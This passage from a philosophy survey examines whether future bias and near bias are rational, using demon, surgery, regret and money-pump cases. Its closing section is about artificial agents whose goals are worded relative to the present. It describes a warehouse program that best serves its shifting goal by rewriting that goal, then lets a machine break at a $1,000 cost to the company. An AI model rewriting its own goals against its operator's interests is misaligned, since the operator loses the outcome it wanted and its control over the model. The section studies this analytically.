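In Podgorski's version, an evil but honest demon has spent several days giving a man called Tim thousands of equally unpleasant shocks, so many that Tim has lost count. Before the demon lets him go, Tim may press a button to give himself one more shock. The demon explains that he based the number of earlier shocks on instructions that a minion brought by time machine a few days ago. He is about to send the minion back in time with those instructions, and what they contain depends on whether Tim presses the button.

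| Tim's choice | Past shocks | Future shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| Refuse | 10,005 | 0 | 10,005 |

Tim can't change the past in the sense of having had 10,005 shocks and then making it true that he had only 10,000. He has had one number or the other all along. But he had that number because of the choice he is making now, so he can affect it.

If Tim is temporally neutral, he will press the button, because that gives him four fewer shocks in total. If he gives past shocks a weight of p and future shocks a weight of 1, his weighted total is 10,000p + 1 if he presses and 10,005p if he refuses. He should therefore refuse if p is below one fifth. Here future bias affects what he does, whatever his attitude to risk.

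Tarsney finds it reasonable for Tim to refuse. Some people defend future bias as a useful rule of thumb that we have because we can affect only the future, and Tarsney uses the case against them. Tim *can* affect the past, so if it is still reasonable for him to care less about it, the rule of thumb can't be what justifies future bias. The other standard defence appeals to the passage of time. Tarsney therefore suggests that people who don't believe that time passes may have to revise their attitudes to past and future pain quite radically.

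The argument depends on how reasonable refusing seems, and the survey gives only partial support. When refusing meant a hundred extra past shocks, most people said they would refuse, but fewer than half judged refusing the better choice. There are also defences besides Tarsney's two, such as Karhu's, which appeals to the way a person's later mind depends on her earlier one. But Tim's case is awkward for Karhu's defence too, because some of Tim's past pain depends on what he now decides.

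### Replacing the time machine with a prediction

Many people think time travel is impossible, and some may suspect it makes rational choice too confusing for cases like Tim's to be informative. Podgorski explains that Tarsney can replace time travel with the structure of Newcomb's problem, though the case then works only on one theory of rational choice.

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor of such choices has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the person would take both. Nothing the person does now can change what is in the closed box.

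The two main theories of rational choice disagree about what to do. As Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes them, evidential decision theory evaluates an option by its evidential connections to possible outcomes, whereas causal decision theory looks at what a person believes about its causal connections to them. Ahmed gives simple formulas for both, which amount to this:

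evidential value of an option = Σ (probability of the outcome, *given that* the person takes the option) × (value of the outcome)

causal value of an option = Σ (probability that the outcome *would result if* the person took the option) × (value of the outcome)

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the person values every dollar equally. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so the evidential value of that choice is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes. But taking both doesn't cause the million to disappear. Whatever is in the closed box, the person will be $1,000 richer if she takes both, so causal decision theory recommends taking both.

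The same thing happens if the demon has no time machine but is very good at predicting what Tim will do. Several days ago, the demon predicted whether Tim would press the button and planned the shocks accordingly.

| | Demon predicted that Tim would press | Demon predicted that Tim would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tim presses | 10,001 | 10,006 |
| Tim refuses | 10,000 | 10,005 |

According to causal decision theory, Tim should refuse. His choice can't affect the past shocks, and in each column, pressing the button adds one shock. This is true however much he cares about the past, so a neutral Tim and a future-biased Tim should both refuse.

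According to evidential decision theory, what Tim should do depends on how much he cares about the past. If he gives past and future shocks equal weight and the demon is right 99% of the time, he expects about 10,001 shocks in total if he presses the button and 10,005 if he refuses, so he should press it. Refusing would be evidence that he had already suffered about five more shocks. If he gives past shocks a tenth of the usual weight, those extra past shocks count for only about half a future shock, and he should refuse. The prediction version therefore makes future bias relevant to action only if evidential decision theory is correct. In the time-travel version, Tim's choice is both a cause of the number of past shocks and evidence about it, so causal decision theorists can also accept that his future bias makes a difference.

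### Exploiting Tim without using risk

Tim's refusal doesn't make him exploitable because, although he suffers four extra shocks, he thinks the exchange is good when he chooses. Podgorski adds an earlier offer that does make him exploitable.

On the first day, the demon offers to make the next three shocks painless. In return, Tim must accept two extra painful shocks several days later, after he has decided about the button. All of these shocks are still in the future, so Tim prefers two to three and accepts. Days later he refuses to press the button, as before. He ends up with 10,004 painful shocks, 10,002 before his final decision and two after it. If he had turned down the first offer and pressed the button, he would have had 10,001.

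| First offer | Button | Painful shocks before the final decision | Painful shocks after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Refuse | 10,002 | 2 | 10,004 |
| Turn down | Press | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| Accept | Press | 9,997 | 3 | 10,000 |
| Turn down | Refuse | 10,005 | 0 | 10,005 |

On the first day, 10,001 shocks are clearly better for Tim than 10,004. By the final decision he cares less about the past, but turning down the offer and pressing the button would still have been better, because it would have given him two fewer past shocks and one fewer future shock. He has therefore ended up worse off by his own preferences at both times.

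Knowing the demon's whole plan in advance doesn't help Tim, just as foresight didn't help Dougherty's patient. On the first day, accepting the offer will save him one shock whether or not he later presses the button. At the end, refusing to press will spare him one future shock but add five past ones, whether or not he accepted the offer. If his p is below one fifth, he will accept the offer and refuse to press. If he were neutral between past and future, he would still accept the offer, but he would then press the button and suffer only 10,000 shocks.

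Podgorski thinks this is a cleaner test than Dougherty's because Tim's attitude to risk can't explain the result. But Dougherty's case requires only amnesia and some unusual pills, whereas Podgorski's requires a time machine or a demon who can predict Tim's choices. The demon version also depends on evidential decision theory. A neutral Tim who followed causal decision theory would accept the first offer and refuse to press the button. If the demon had predicted this, Tim would suffer the same 10,004 shocks without being future-biased.

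## Regret, and trading pain against other goods

Future bias harmed Dougherty's patient only in a case involving amnesia and two unusual pills, and it harmed Tim only in a case involving a demon. In *Against Time Bias*, Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan (2015) look for problems with future bias in a much more ordinary case, booking a dinner. They argue against the hybrid view and conclude that anyone who rejects near bias should reject future bias too.

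On Monday morning, Jack wins a free meal at a fancy French restaurant, which he can have on any night that week. It will be equally good and equally certain whichever night he picks. He picks Monday, and the meal is as delicious as he expected. On Tuesday he would prefer the meal to be still ahead of him, so he regrets not picking a later night. Greene and Sullivan use "regret" to mean only a preference that one had chosen differently, so Jack need not feel bad about his choice.

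The example assumes that Jack isn't near-biased. If he were, on Monday he would value a later meal less, and he would have a reason to go early. The argument therefore threatens the hybrid view in particular.

It also relies on a principle that Greene and Sullivan call Weak No Regrets. Someone who knows the effects of all her options may rationally avoid the ones she knows she will regret in favour of one she knows she will never regret. Podgorski sets out the argument roughly like this:

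1. A future-biased person will regret having a pleasure any earlier than the last possible moment, even if it would have been worse then.
2. She won't regret having it at the last possible moment.
3. It is irrational to put a pleasure off until the last possible moment.
4. So a future-biased person who avoids regret is irrational.
5. If she is irrational, then either avoiding regret or future bias is irrational.
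6. Avoiding regret is not irrational.
7. So future bias is irrational.

One could reply to Step 5, as to the pain pump, that the fault might lie only in combining the two preferences. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps* adds that a preference deserves criticism only if people who have it can typically be faulted for having it, and a person with just one of these two preferences has done nothing wrong.

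### When the later meal is worse

The argument is most striking when waiting makes the pleasure smaller. Greene and Sullivan imagine Billy, who can have two cookies now or one later. If he gives past pleasures no weight, he will regret choosing the two cookies as soon as he has eaten them, because he could have had one to look forward to. To avoid that regret, he would have to choose the single cookie.

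Podgorski answers that Billy would regret that choice too, and sooner. When he chooses, both options are in the future, and he picks the worse one. Greene and Sullivan count only the regret that comes after the pleasure.

A numerical example shows the scope of this objection. Suppose Jack's meal would be worth 10 on Monday but only 6 on Sunday, and he gives past pleasures a fifth of the weight of future ones.

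| When he compares them | Monday's meal | Sunday's meal | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | 10 | 6 | Monday's |
| Tuesday to Sunday afternoon | 2 | 6 | Sunday's |
| The following week | 2 | 1.2 | Monday's |

If Jack books Sunday, he will regret it at once. The regret will stop during the week, but it will return permanently once Sunday's meal is over. (If he gave the past no weight, he would be indifferent by then.) Neither night is free of regret, so Weak No Regrets doesn't imply that he may choose the worse meal.

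If both meals are worth 10, the argument works better. Jack is indifferent on Monday morning, prefers Sunday's meal during the week, and is indifferent again once both nights have passed, so Sunday is the only night he will never regret choosing. But the conclusion is then only that he is allowed to wait a few days for an equally good meal, and Podgorski doesn't find that so bad. Greene and Sullivan could make the conclusion worse by claiming that rational people *must* avoid regret, but that claim would be much harder to defend.

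Kauppinen, in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, mentions a more worrying version with no final date, in which Jack has a reason to keep waiting forever. He would end up like Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which never collected its reward. Strictly, though, Weak No Regrets doesn't recommend waiting forever, because Jack would again regret every option, including never going.

### Regrets that fade

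Bnefsi, in *Future Bias and Regret*, replies that Jack's regret is only temporary. By the following week, every meal he could have booked will be in the past, and he will no longer care which night he chose. Bnefsi thinks it is rational to avoid permanent regret but not always rational to avoid temporary regret. A diner who orders an unfamiliar dish may envy other diners for a while and then come to enjoy her food, and someone who never took that risk would miss a lot.

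This is convincing when the option has something else in its favour, as the unfamiliar dish does. A better meal would outweigh a few days of regret. But if Jack's seven meals are equally good, nothing outweighs even a brief regret, and it is hard to see why he shouldn't be allowed to avoid it. The regret might also last much longer if the restaurant gave him forty years instead of a week.

In Billy's case, Bnefsi relies on regret coming in degrees. If Billy can have the single cookie whenever he likes, he will regret the day he picks, because he could have waited longer. Both options then bring regret, so he should choose the two cookies, the less regrettable option.

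Bnefsi also suspects that the word "regret" causes some of the trouble. People who regret something usually think they chose badly, and Jack has no reason to think so. If we say instead that he changes his mind for a few days, it is less obvious that he should go out of his way to prevent it.

Dorsey (2017), in *Future‐Bias*, and Tarsney had already resisted the argument. According to Bnefsi, critics have questioned whether it is always permissible to avoid certain regret, and whether the resulting plans are irrational. Kauppinen credits Dorsey with showing that intuitions about such cases are less firm than they seem. Podgorski reports that Tarsney distrusts arguments from exploitation because ordinary changes of preference can get people into similar trouble. If so, arguments from regret deserve the same suspicion, since people whose tastes have changed often wish they had chosen differently.

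### A dessert nobody would regret

Pettigrew's example of the taste pills shows how badly a person can do by avoiding regret. A laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, then serves the sorbet for dessert. The second starts with a pill that makes him hate both, though the ice cream slightly less, then serves the ice cream for dessert.

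After the first menu, he will wish he had been given the ice cream, so he will regret his choice. After the second, he will have no regrets, because the sorbet would have been even worse. If he is determined to avoid regret, he must therefore choose a dessert he will hate over one he will love.

Podgorski concludes that avoiding regret is a rule of thumb that works well as long as people's preferences stay the same. Wanting a life without regrets is reasonable, but it is one concern among others. Greene and Sullivan's argument works only if people treat avoiding regret as more important than everything else.

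He also suggests repairing the argument by limiting the principle to regrets one endorses in advance. The diner doesn't yet have the desires the pill will give him, so he needn't take the resulting regret seriously. But Jack's regret on Tuesday comes from a bias he already had the day before. If having the bias on Monday commits him to endorsing it later (an idea the next section examines), he should take that regret more seriously.

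The taste pills don't refute this version of the argument. But on Monday morning, and again after both nights had passed, Jack would still regret having booked a worse meal, and he endorses those regrets too. The repaired argument therefore supports only the milder conclusion that he may wait until Sunday for an equally good meal.

### What an hour of pain is worth

Dougherty (2015) argues in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* that future bias also affects how people trade pleasures and pains for other things, such as money or a tidy lawn. A future-biased person gives an experience less weight once it is over, while the other things keep their value. She therefore judges the same bargain differently before and after the experience.

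Suppose a researcher offers a woman money to endure an hour of pain. She minds an hour of future pain as much as losing $80, but an hour of past pain only as much as losing $16.

| Offer | Value of the bargain beforehand | Value of the bargain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 − 80 = 20 | 100 − 16 = 84 |
| $60 | 60 − 80 = −20 | 60 − 16 = 44 |

She accepts $100, and the next day the bargain seems more than four times as good. If the offer is $60, she turns it down and the next day wishes she had taken it, though she has learned nothing new about the pain or the money. The same will happen with any offer between $16 and $80.

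Dougherty's own examples are about Victoria, who has the same attitude to the past. On Friday she is choosing between sunbathing and mowing the lawn for an hour on Saturday. Sunbathing is worth 10 to her. Mowing is worth −10, but a tidy lawn is worth 15, so mowing comes to 5 overall and she chooses to sunbathe. When the hour is over, the sunbathing is worth only 2, while mowing would have been worth 15 − 2 = 13, so she wishes she had mowed the lawn.

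In another example, future bias changes what Victoria does. She volunteers to clear rubbish from a riverbank, which she finds mildly painful, and decides on Saturday that five hours would be her fair share. On Sunday she works for five hours and is about to go home. But those hours are now in the past, so together they count for no more than one future hour. She concludes that she still owes the equivalent of four future hours and goes back to work.

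After nine hours, her sacrifice counts as 1.8 future hours, so she still has 3.2 hours left. If she keeps recalculating, her total will approach 25 hours, the point at which her past work counts as five. If she gave past pain no weight, she would never finish.

The last example is a restaurant that asks guests to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Victoria expects 50 minutes of pleasure, values each minute at a dollar, and takes out a $50 note. After dinner, the 50 minutes are worth no more to her than ten future ones, so she leaves $10. Dougherty also mentions a real practice he heard about from Callender, where strangers in New York clear snow from outside a house and then ask the owner for money. Future-biased shovellers would ask for less after the work than before it.

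### One price for past and future

Dougherty thinks it is irrational for Victoria to be willing to pay $50 before dinner but only $10 after it. A dollar she spends now is a dollar she won't have later, and her past and future selves are as much her as her present self is. He says she should therefore ask "How much is it worth to me, period?" and settle on a price she can accept at every time. He doesn't object to paying after a meal, or to changing one's mind in general.

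His general argument has two premises:

1. If you are indifferent between a certain amount of some good and an experience in your future, you must be indifferent between the same amount of the good and that experience in your past.
2. If you are indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, you must be indifferent between A and C.
3. So you must be indifferent between having an experience in your future and having it in your past.

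For example, if a minute of future pleasure is worth a dollar to Victoria, a minute of past pleasure must also be worth a dollar. The two minutes are then worth the same to her, so she can't be future-biased. She also can't be biased only when she compares one pleasure with another, just as someone who values a dollar and a euro at 100 yen each can't consistently prefer the euro.

A defender of future bias will reject the first premise, since someone who can reasonably care less about past pleasures can also reasonably give up less for them. Dougherty accepts that it is reasonable to be more confident in future bias than in his premises. He asks only that people judge Victoria's behaviour before thinking about Parfit's patient. If her behaviour seems irrational, they should be a little less confident that future bias is rational, and other arguments may reduce their confidence further.

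He also claims that people already make such exchanges neutrally. Someone who chooses to sleep late instead of doing her chores doesn't normally regret it just because the sleep is over. The data-entry study by Caruso and colleagues somewhat supports this, since people who priced both past and future work priced them equally. Dougherty, however, cites the study as evidence that timing does affect people's decisions.

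But this may show only that people have stable ideas about fair prices. How much Victoria owes for a meal, or how much work counts as her share, need not depend on how much she cares about the experience now. Someone can think five hours of unpleasant work deserve the same pay before and after doing them, and still be very glad they are over. Dougherty tries to exclude fairness by having the restaurant ask only what the meal is worth to her. But that is an odd question, and $10 then seems like an honest answer. The riverbank example is more persuasive because Victoria does far more work than she ever thought she should, but she could avoid this by measuring her share in hours.

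### Hopes and choices

Kauppinen finds the neutralists' examples fairly convincing, but thinks they rule out only some future bias. He defends a principle he calls Only Action Fixes Utility. If a person acts on a valuation of an experience, she must keep that valuation afterwards, unless she learns something new about the experience. If she never acts on it, she may let it change as time passes, at least if the experience is a pleasure or pain.

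Jack booked Monday's meal because he valued it at 10, so on Tuesday he must still value it at 10. He then has nothing to regret and no reason to postpone the meal. Victoria can go home after five hours. Parfit's patient didn't choose either operation, so he may hope that he has had the longer one. Kauppinen calls the patient's attitude "pure" future bias, meaning that it guides no action.

To test the principle, Kauppinen imagines a patient choosing between a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a two-hour operation on Thursday. The patient sensibly picks Thursday. When she wakes on Wednesday, she may be disappointed that the operation is still ahead, but Kauppinen thinks she shouldn't wish she had chosen the longer one. If her mother had chosen for her, though, she could rationally wish her mother had picked Tuesday. Kauppinen doesn't find this difference strange, because people have to take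 responsibility for their own choices, so a sergeant can fairly remind a complaining recruit that nobody made him sign up.

Kauppinen points out that the neutralists' own reasons concern action, which makes this rule look less like one made to fit the examples. Dougherty's pain pump was about the trouble that inconsistent preferences cause when people act, and his argument about Victoria appeals to her need for a stable plan. Those are reasons for her to keep the same valuation of whatever she plans and pays for, but they don't show that she must do so for pains she never had any choice about.

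Another of Kauppinen's cases raises a difficulty for the principle. The patient chooses Thursday but learns on Wednesday that, because of a clerical error, the operation has already taken place. He thinks she may be relieved, since her choice made no difference. But she did act on how much she valued avoiding the pain, and if she still gave the pain full weight, she would have no reason to be relieved that it was over. The principle as he states it therefore seems to rule out the relief he accepts, so he would have to limit it to choices that take effect.

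It also lets equal past pains count differently. Suppose a woman accepted an hour of pain in return for money, and on another occasion suffered three hours of equally intense pain from an accident. She must give the first hour its full weight, but could give the accident a fifth of the usual weight, so that it counts as only 0.6 of an hour. If she could wish away one of the two, she could rationally choose to wish away the single hour. Having chosen that pain may be a reason not to complain about it, but it is hard to see why it should make the pain matter more than a longer one she didn't choose.

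Even if Kauppinen is right, he concedes much to the neutralist. On his view, a rational person treats past and future experiences alike when she books a meal, sets a price or decides how long to work. She also can't wish that she had chosen a longer pain just because it would be over by now. She can be future-biased only about experiences that don't depend on her choices. This still allows the hope of Parfit's patient, which convinced many people that future bias is reasonable.

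A neutralist can criticise that hope only by returning to the argument that the difference between past and future is arbitrary. Kauppinen answers that some people are pleased when a pain is over, just as some prefer chocolate ice cream to peppermint, and that neither preference needs a deeper reason. The comparison is not very close, because the two ice creams taste different, while an hour of surgery hurts as much on Tuesday as on Thursday.

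## Whether being exploitable over time shows irrationality

A hyperbolic discounter can lose money to a trader, and a future-biased person can, in contrived cases, end up with extra pain for nothing. Many economists and philosophers conclude that something must be wrong with such people's preferences. The inference is the same for both biases:

1. A person with the bias will accept a series of offers that leaves her worse off by her own preferences at every time.
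2. It is irrational to have preferences like that.
3. So the bias is irrational.

*Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) gives a deliberately extreme example. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she values it at only 0.2. So on Monday she trades 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday, and on Tuesday she trades 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. The last two columns show how much she values each outcome on Monday and Tuesday, measured in Wednesday's units.

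| Trades she accepts | Wednesday | Thursday | Worth on Monday | Worth on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 108 | 72 |
| Only Monday's | 40 | 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Only Tuesday's | 70 | 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

She ends up with 50 units on each day, but she could have had 60 on each, and on both Monday and Tuesday she prefers that outcome.

This differs from the complaint that time-biased people get less pleasure overall, which can apply to a single choice, such as taking five units of pleasure now over ten next month. Podgorski points out that objecting to this choice only repeats the argument from prudence, which would count equally against exponential discounters and Garfield. The person who took the five units can also say that she got what she wanted, while Alice can't say that about her two 50s on either day. Alice's preferences defeat one another,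 so her case should trouble even a Humean.

Foresight doesn't help Alice if Tuesday's offer will come whatever she does on Monday. She knows she will accept it, so on Monday she is choosing between accepting that day's trade too, which is worth 90 to her, and refusing it, which is worth 86.

Ahmed says only that exploitability gives a reason to call her irrational. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, is more doubtful. To exploit her, a trader has to know that she will change her mind and at what prices, and most people never meet such a trader. Her discounting may also be almost exponential. If her weights for three successive periods are 1, 0.5 and 0.24, they differ from an exponential discounter's only in the third period, where the exponential weight would be 0.25, and she may die before that period.

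Callender also mentions a similar argument about belief. Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. But those laws require her to be certain of every logical truth, and it hardly seems irrational to be unsure about a theorem she has no proof of.

The shortage of clever traders isn't a complete answer, because Lattimore and Hutter's agent failed to collect its reward even though nobody was exploiting it. A critic can also say that the trader only takes advantage of an existing conflict. But Alice holds the conflicting preferences on different days, so the critic has to explain why they need to agree.

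### Rationality at a moment

Hedden thinks being exploitable over time doesn't show irrationality. He defends time-slice rationality, the view that all requirements of rationality apply to a person at a single moment. On this view, if Alice's preferences are coherent on Monday and coherent on Tuesday, she has done nothing irrational. Podgorski describes two arguments for this view.

The first argument starts from internalism, the view that whether someone is rational depends only on her own perspective. Two people with the same beliefs, desires and other mental states are equally rational, even if one is the victim of an elaborate deception. Hedden adds that only her present perspective matters now. On Tuesday, what Alice wanted on Monday is as much outside that perspective as what her neighbour wants.

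The second argument is based on puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman's body, destroys it and immediately builds a duplicate somewhere else. Philosophers disagree about whether she has travelled or died. If the woman who steps out discounts the future differently from the woman who stepped in, this would break a requirement to discount consistently over time only if they are the same person. Hedden thinks we can tell whether each of them is rational without settling that question.

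Neither argument is decisive. Alice's preferences on Monday were her own, unlike her neighbour's, and the dispute is over whether that matters. In the machine case, it may be unclear whether anyone has broken the requirement. It is equally unclear whether the woman who steps out must keep the first woman's promises, yet nobody concludes that promises don't bind people over time. Hedden's view also seems too lenient, since it implies that someone who adopted a new and coherent set of goals every minute, and so never finished anything, could be perfectly rational.

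Podgorski, who published several challenges to Hedden in 2016, says that these arguments are far from widely accepted among philosophers. He still thinks it is a weakness in the case against time bias if it has to take sides. Dougherty does take a side, because he thinks of people as agents who persist over time. But people aren't irrational just because their preferences clash with someone else's, so, as Dougherty concedes, the more we think of time-slices as separate agents, the less reason we have to expect their preferences to fit together.

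### Who chooses the whole series?

Hedden and the philosopher Isaac Levi raise a different objection, suggesting that exploitability is a sign of irrationality only if there is a time when the person controls all the choices that lead to the loss. Alice controls one trade on Monday and the other on Tuesday. If she could decide on both on Monday, she would accept only Monday's, and if she could decide on both on Tuesday, only Tuesday's. She would never choose to accept both, so her loss may be due to a lack of control.

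Dougherty discusses a similar idea, citing Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who argued in 2004 that rational people do badly in certain puzzles involving infinity because they can't bind themselves to a plan, not because they are irrational. He is unsure how much follows from such puzzles. He also warns that the same reasoning would apply to circular preferences, since someone who has them could escape a money pump if she could bind her later choices. Money pumps would then fail to show that circular preferences are irrational, though most decision theorists believe they do show this.

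But one can accept Levi and Hedden's objection without defending circular preferences, which cause trouble even in a single choice. Alice, by contrast, has a best option on each day, so controlling both trades would solve her problem.

Pettigrew accepts that Alice has a better pair of *choices*, since she could refuse both trades, but he objects that this doesn't make her preferences irrational. To show that they are, he thinks, a critic must find alternative *preferences* that would never serve her worse. Temporal neutrality would sometimes serve her worse. A neutral Alice would accept Monday's trade and refuse Tuesday's, getting 40 and 90. By the actual Alice's weights on Tuesday, that is worth 58, less than the 60 she gets by being exploited. Pettigrew argues that any other replacement would also lead, in some situation, to a choice that is worse by her actual preferences.

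This seems true, but the test is very easy to pass. If two sets of preferences differ, they rank some pair of options differently, and a person with the replacement preferences who faces that pair will choose the option the original person considers worse. Circular preferences pass the test for the same reason. Pettigrew's objection therefore counts against money-pump arguments against preferences of every kind, and someone who finds any of those arguments convincing has a reason to doubt his test.

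### When tastes change

People whose tastes change can also be exploited. Someone who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday will pay to swap an orange for an apple on Monday, then pay to swap back on Tuesday. More serious changes also make people exploitable. Podgorski gives the example of a person who cares most about her career until she has a child, and Dougherty mentions someone who is liberal in youth and predictably conservative in middle age. Few people would call either irrational, so exploitability doesn't seem to be enough to show irrationality.

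Callender thinks that always sticking to an earlier preference could itself be odd. He imagines someone who buys a bright orange car and explains that it is what he preferred ten years ago. We might expect his present choice to match his earlier preference if he had correctly foreseen everything he would learn and how he would change, but people rarely foresee all of that.

One reply is that many changes of taste are superficial. Callender's favourite ice cream used to be coffee and is now chocolate, but he may always have wanted whichever flavour he would enjoy most. Hedden's principle about ultimate preferences, which he later rejected, allows for changes like this. But Alice can give the same reply. She has always wanted her pleasures soon, and she applies the same discount function every day. Described this way, she is exploitable because her preferences stay the same.

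### Must a person stay equally patient?

If Alice had still valued Thursday's units at 0.8 on Tuesday, she would have refused the second trade. The argument against her therefore works only if she keeps the same discount function, as stationarity requires. A critic can limit the argument to people who do this, but then we can't tell whether someone's discounting today is irrational until we know how she will discount tomorrow. The critic can avoid this problem by claiming that rationality requires stationarity. A near-biased person who doesn't discount exponentially would then violate one requirement by keeping her discount function and another by changing it.

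Ahmed defends the claim with an example of someone who avoids exploitation by becoming steadily more patient. On the first day, putting a pleasure off from tomorrow to the day after reduces its value to her by a third. A hundred days later, by the same formula, the same delay reduces it by only about 1%. Ahmed asks why how long she has already lived should affect how much she cares about her future.

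Podgorski replies that her increasing patience may be permissible even if no reason supports it, and that her age needn't be what matters. In an example he borrows from Pettigrew, someone discounts her future according to psychological connectedness. If she expects to change more between Friday and Saturday than between Monday and Tuesday, she should discount tomorrow more heavily on Friday than on Monday, even though she doesn't care what day it is. The first reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks that basic preferences need reasons, but they can object that near bias is arbitrary without mentioning exploitation.

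A similar problem affects the case Callender constructs for stationarity. The case starts from the premise that a date is never in itself a reason to care more or less about something, so moving the present and all the rewards later by the same amount shouldn't change anyone's ranking. Callender's *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* also starts from neutrality, though Callender himself disputes the arguments in both papers. Podgorski objects that critics of near bias can't assume neutrality when they are trying to establish it.

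Callender's own doubts come partly from ordinary life. When he was young, he never filled the tank of his unreliable car because he didn't expect the car to last long enough to use all the fuel. People who know roughly how long they will live have similar reasons to change how they plan as they age.

He also cites a 2017 study in rural Nigeria by Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in which more people violated stationarity than violated either constant discounting or time consistency. Some of those who changed their plans were short of money after their income fell unexpectedly, so the change was probably sensible. These examples show that people often have good reasons to become more or less patient, but a defender of stationarity can set them aside as responses to new circumstances, because they don't show whether a *pure* time preference may change.

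Stationarity is also a requirement on a person over time, so Hedden's arguments apply to it too. If other preferences are allowed to change, defenders of stationarity must explain why time preferences are not. Podgorski notes that philosophers usually criticise a change of preference by showing that it makes a person exploitable. That won't work here, because a change in her discounting may be the only thing that protects her from exploitation.

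### Endorsing one's later preferences

Dougherty suggests that time bias differs from ordinary changes of mind. The person who becomes a conservative never endorses her liberal and conservative views at the same time, whereas a time-biased patient endorses her conflicting preferences throughout. On Monday she already thinks it will be appropriate on Wednesday to want the longer operation to be behind her. Drawing on David Christensen's work on belief and a comment by Lara Buchak, Dougherty finds it plausible that someone who endorses the preferences of all her time-slices ought to "act like a unified entity over time". Hedden would reject this because it is a requirement on how a person acts over time.

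Podgorski revises the idea so that the fault lies entirely in the present:

1. If a near-biased person doesn't discount exponentially, she would be exploitable if she went on discounting in the same way.
2. Her present bias commits her to endorsing now the preferences she would then have.
3. It is irrational to endorse preferences that would make one exploitable.
4. So she is irrational now, however her preferences actually develop.

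He compares this to Kant's view that acting on a principle commits a person to endorsing it for everyone, and that she must not act on it if the result would be self-defeating. Here, however, the commitment covers only the person's own later preferences.

This version has several advantages. It applies to Alice on Monday, before anyone knows how she will discount on Tuesday, and it is compatible with Hedden's view. It also doesn't count ordinary changes of mind as irrational. A young woman who cares most about her career may see her later priorities as a loss of ambition, and when she is older she may attribute her earlier ones to inexperience. On Monday, Alice can't so easily dismiss the impatience she will feel on Tuesday, because she is already just as impatient about the day ahead.

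It is hard to say what endorsement is. If endorsing a preference means believing that it is rational, then the third step implies that nobody can rationally believe that exploitable preferences are rational. But people can have good evidence for that belief, such as the testimony of a careful philosopher like Pettigrew, and it isn't irrational to have been persuaded by him even if he is wrong. A few philosophers hold that every mistake about rationality is itself irrational, but Michael Titelbaum, who defends this position, accepts that it is counterintuitive.

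Endorsing a preference might instead mean wanting to have it, but then the second step looks false. Podgorski imagines someone who cares more about today than tomorrow, but cares equally about tomorrow and every later day. She should now want to be temporally neutral a year from now, because she will then distribute her pleasures as she now prefers. Similarly, if Alice could choose on Monday, she would want to be more patient on Tuesday. Near-biased people often have good reason to hope that they will be less near-biased later.

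The argument therefore needs a third attitude, one that a biased person can't avoid having toward her own later bias. It must also be irrational to have this attitude toward exploitable preferences, for a reason that doesn't assume exploitability is irrational. Podgorski hasn't found such an attitude, though he thinks the search is worthwhile.

Dougherty writes that a time-biased person judges her preferences to be appropriate, which sounds like a belief again. Not every time-biased person makes this judgment, either. Someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement may consider her impatience a weakness, both now and whenever she gives in to it. She is near-biased without endorsing it, so the argument may not apply to her, although she is the kind of person critics of near bias usually have in mind. The argument fits Parfit's patient better, because he probably sees nothing wrong with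 hoping that his operation is over and expects to hope for the same thing next time.

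## Artificial agents whose goals refer to the present

People can't simply remove impatience they dislike in themselves, but an artificial agent that can change its own code might be able to. Miller and Yampolskiy suspect that researchers haven't modelled inconsistent planners who can change their preferences because people mostly can't change theirs.

Whether an agent has a reason to edit itself depends partly on how its goal refers to time. Suppose that on 1 March a company tells a program to run a warehouse as cheaply as possible "over the next thirty days". A machine will break down on 5 April, costing $1,000, unless the program orders a service first. A service costs $100 on 1 March and $300 on 10 March. On 1 March the breakdown is more than thirty days away, so the program does nothing. By 10 March the next thirty days include 5 April, so the program pays $300 for a service it could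 have bought for $100.

If the company had written "until 30 March" instead, the program would still have done nothing on 1 March and the company would still have ended up with a broken machine, but the program's preferences would never have changed. The two instructions cover the same days at the time the company gives them, but only "the next thirty days" moves with the present. That wording gives the program a centered preference, so two copies started a week apart would have different aims, whereas copies with the dated goal would share one.

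Now suppose that the program with the moving goal can foresee what it will do on 10 March, and can rewrite its goal.

| Choice on 1 March | Cost by 30 March | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Order the service now | $100 | $100 |
| Wait, and keep the goal | $300 | $300 |
| Wait, and change the goal to "until 30 March" | $0 | $1,000 |

The program best achieves the goal it has on 1 March by rewriting that goal. It then lets the machine break, and from 31 March it has nothing left to pursue.

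### Freezing a discount function

Miller and Yampolskiy describe a similar change for an agent that gives a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1 + t). They propose that it could replace this weight with

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since it made the change. If the woman who had to choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday made this change on Monday, m would be 1 on Tuesday. Both rewards would keep the weights they had on Monday, and she would wait for the 30 as she planned. By her weights on Monday, the change is worth up to 2 units of immediate reward to her, because it gets her an outcome worth 10 instead of one worth 8.

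This works for any pair of rewards. As a reward comes one day closer, t falls by one and m rises by one, so t + m is always the number of days between the change and the reward. The weight of each date therefore stays fixed after the change, which meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency. The agent's centered preference has become an uncentered preference for dates soon after the change.

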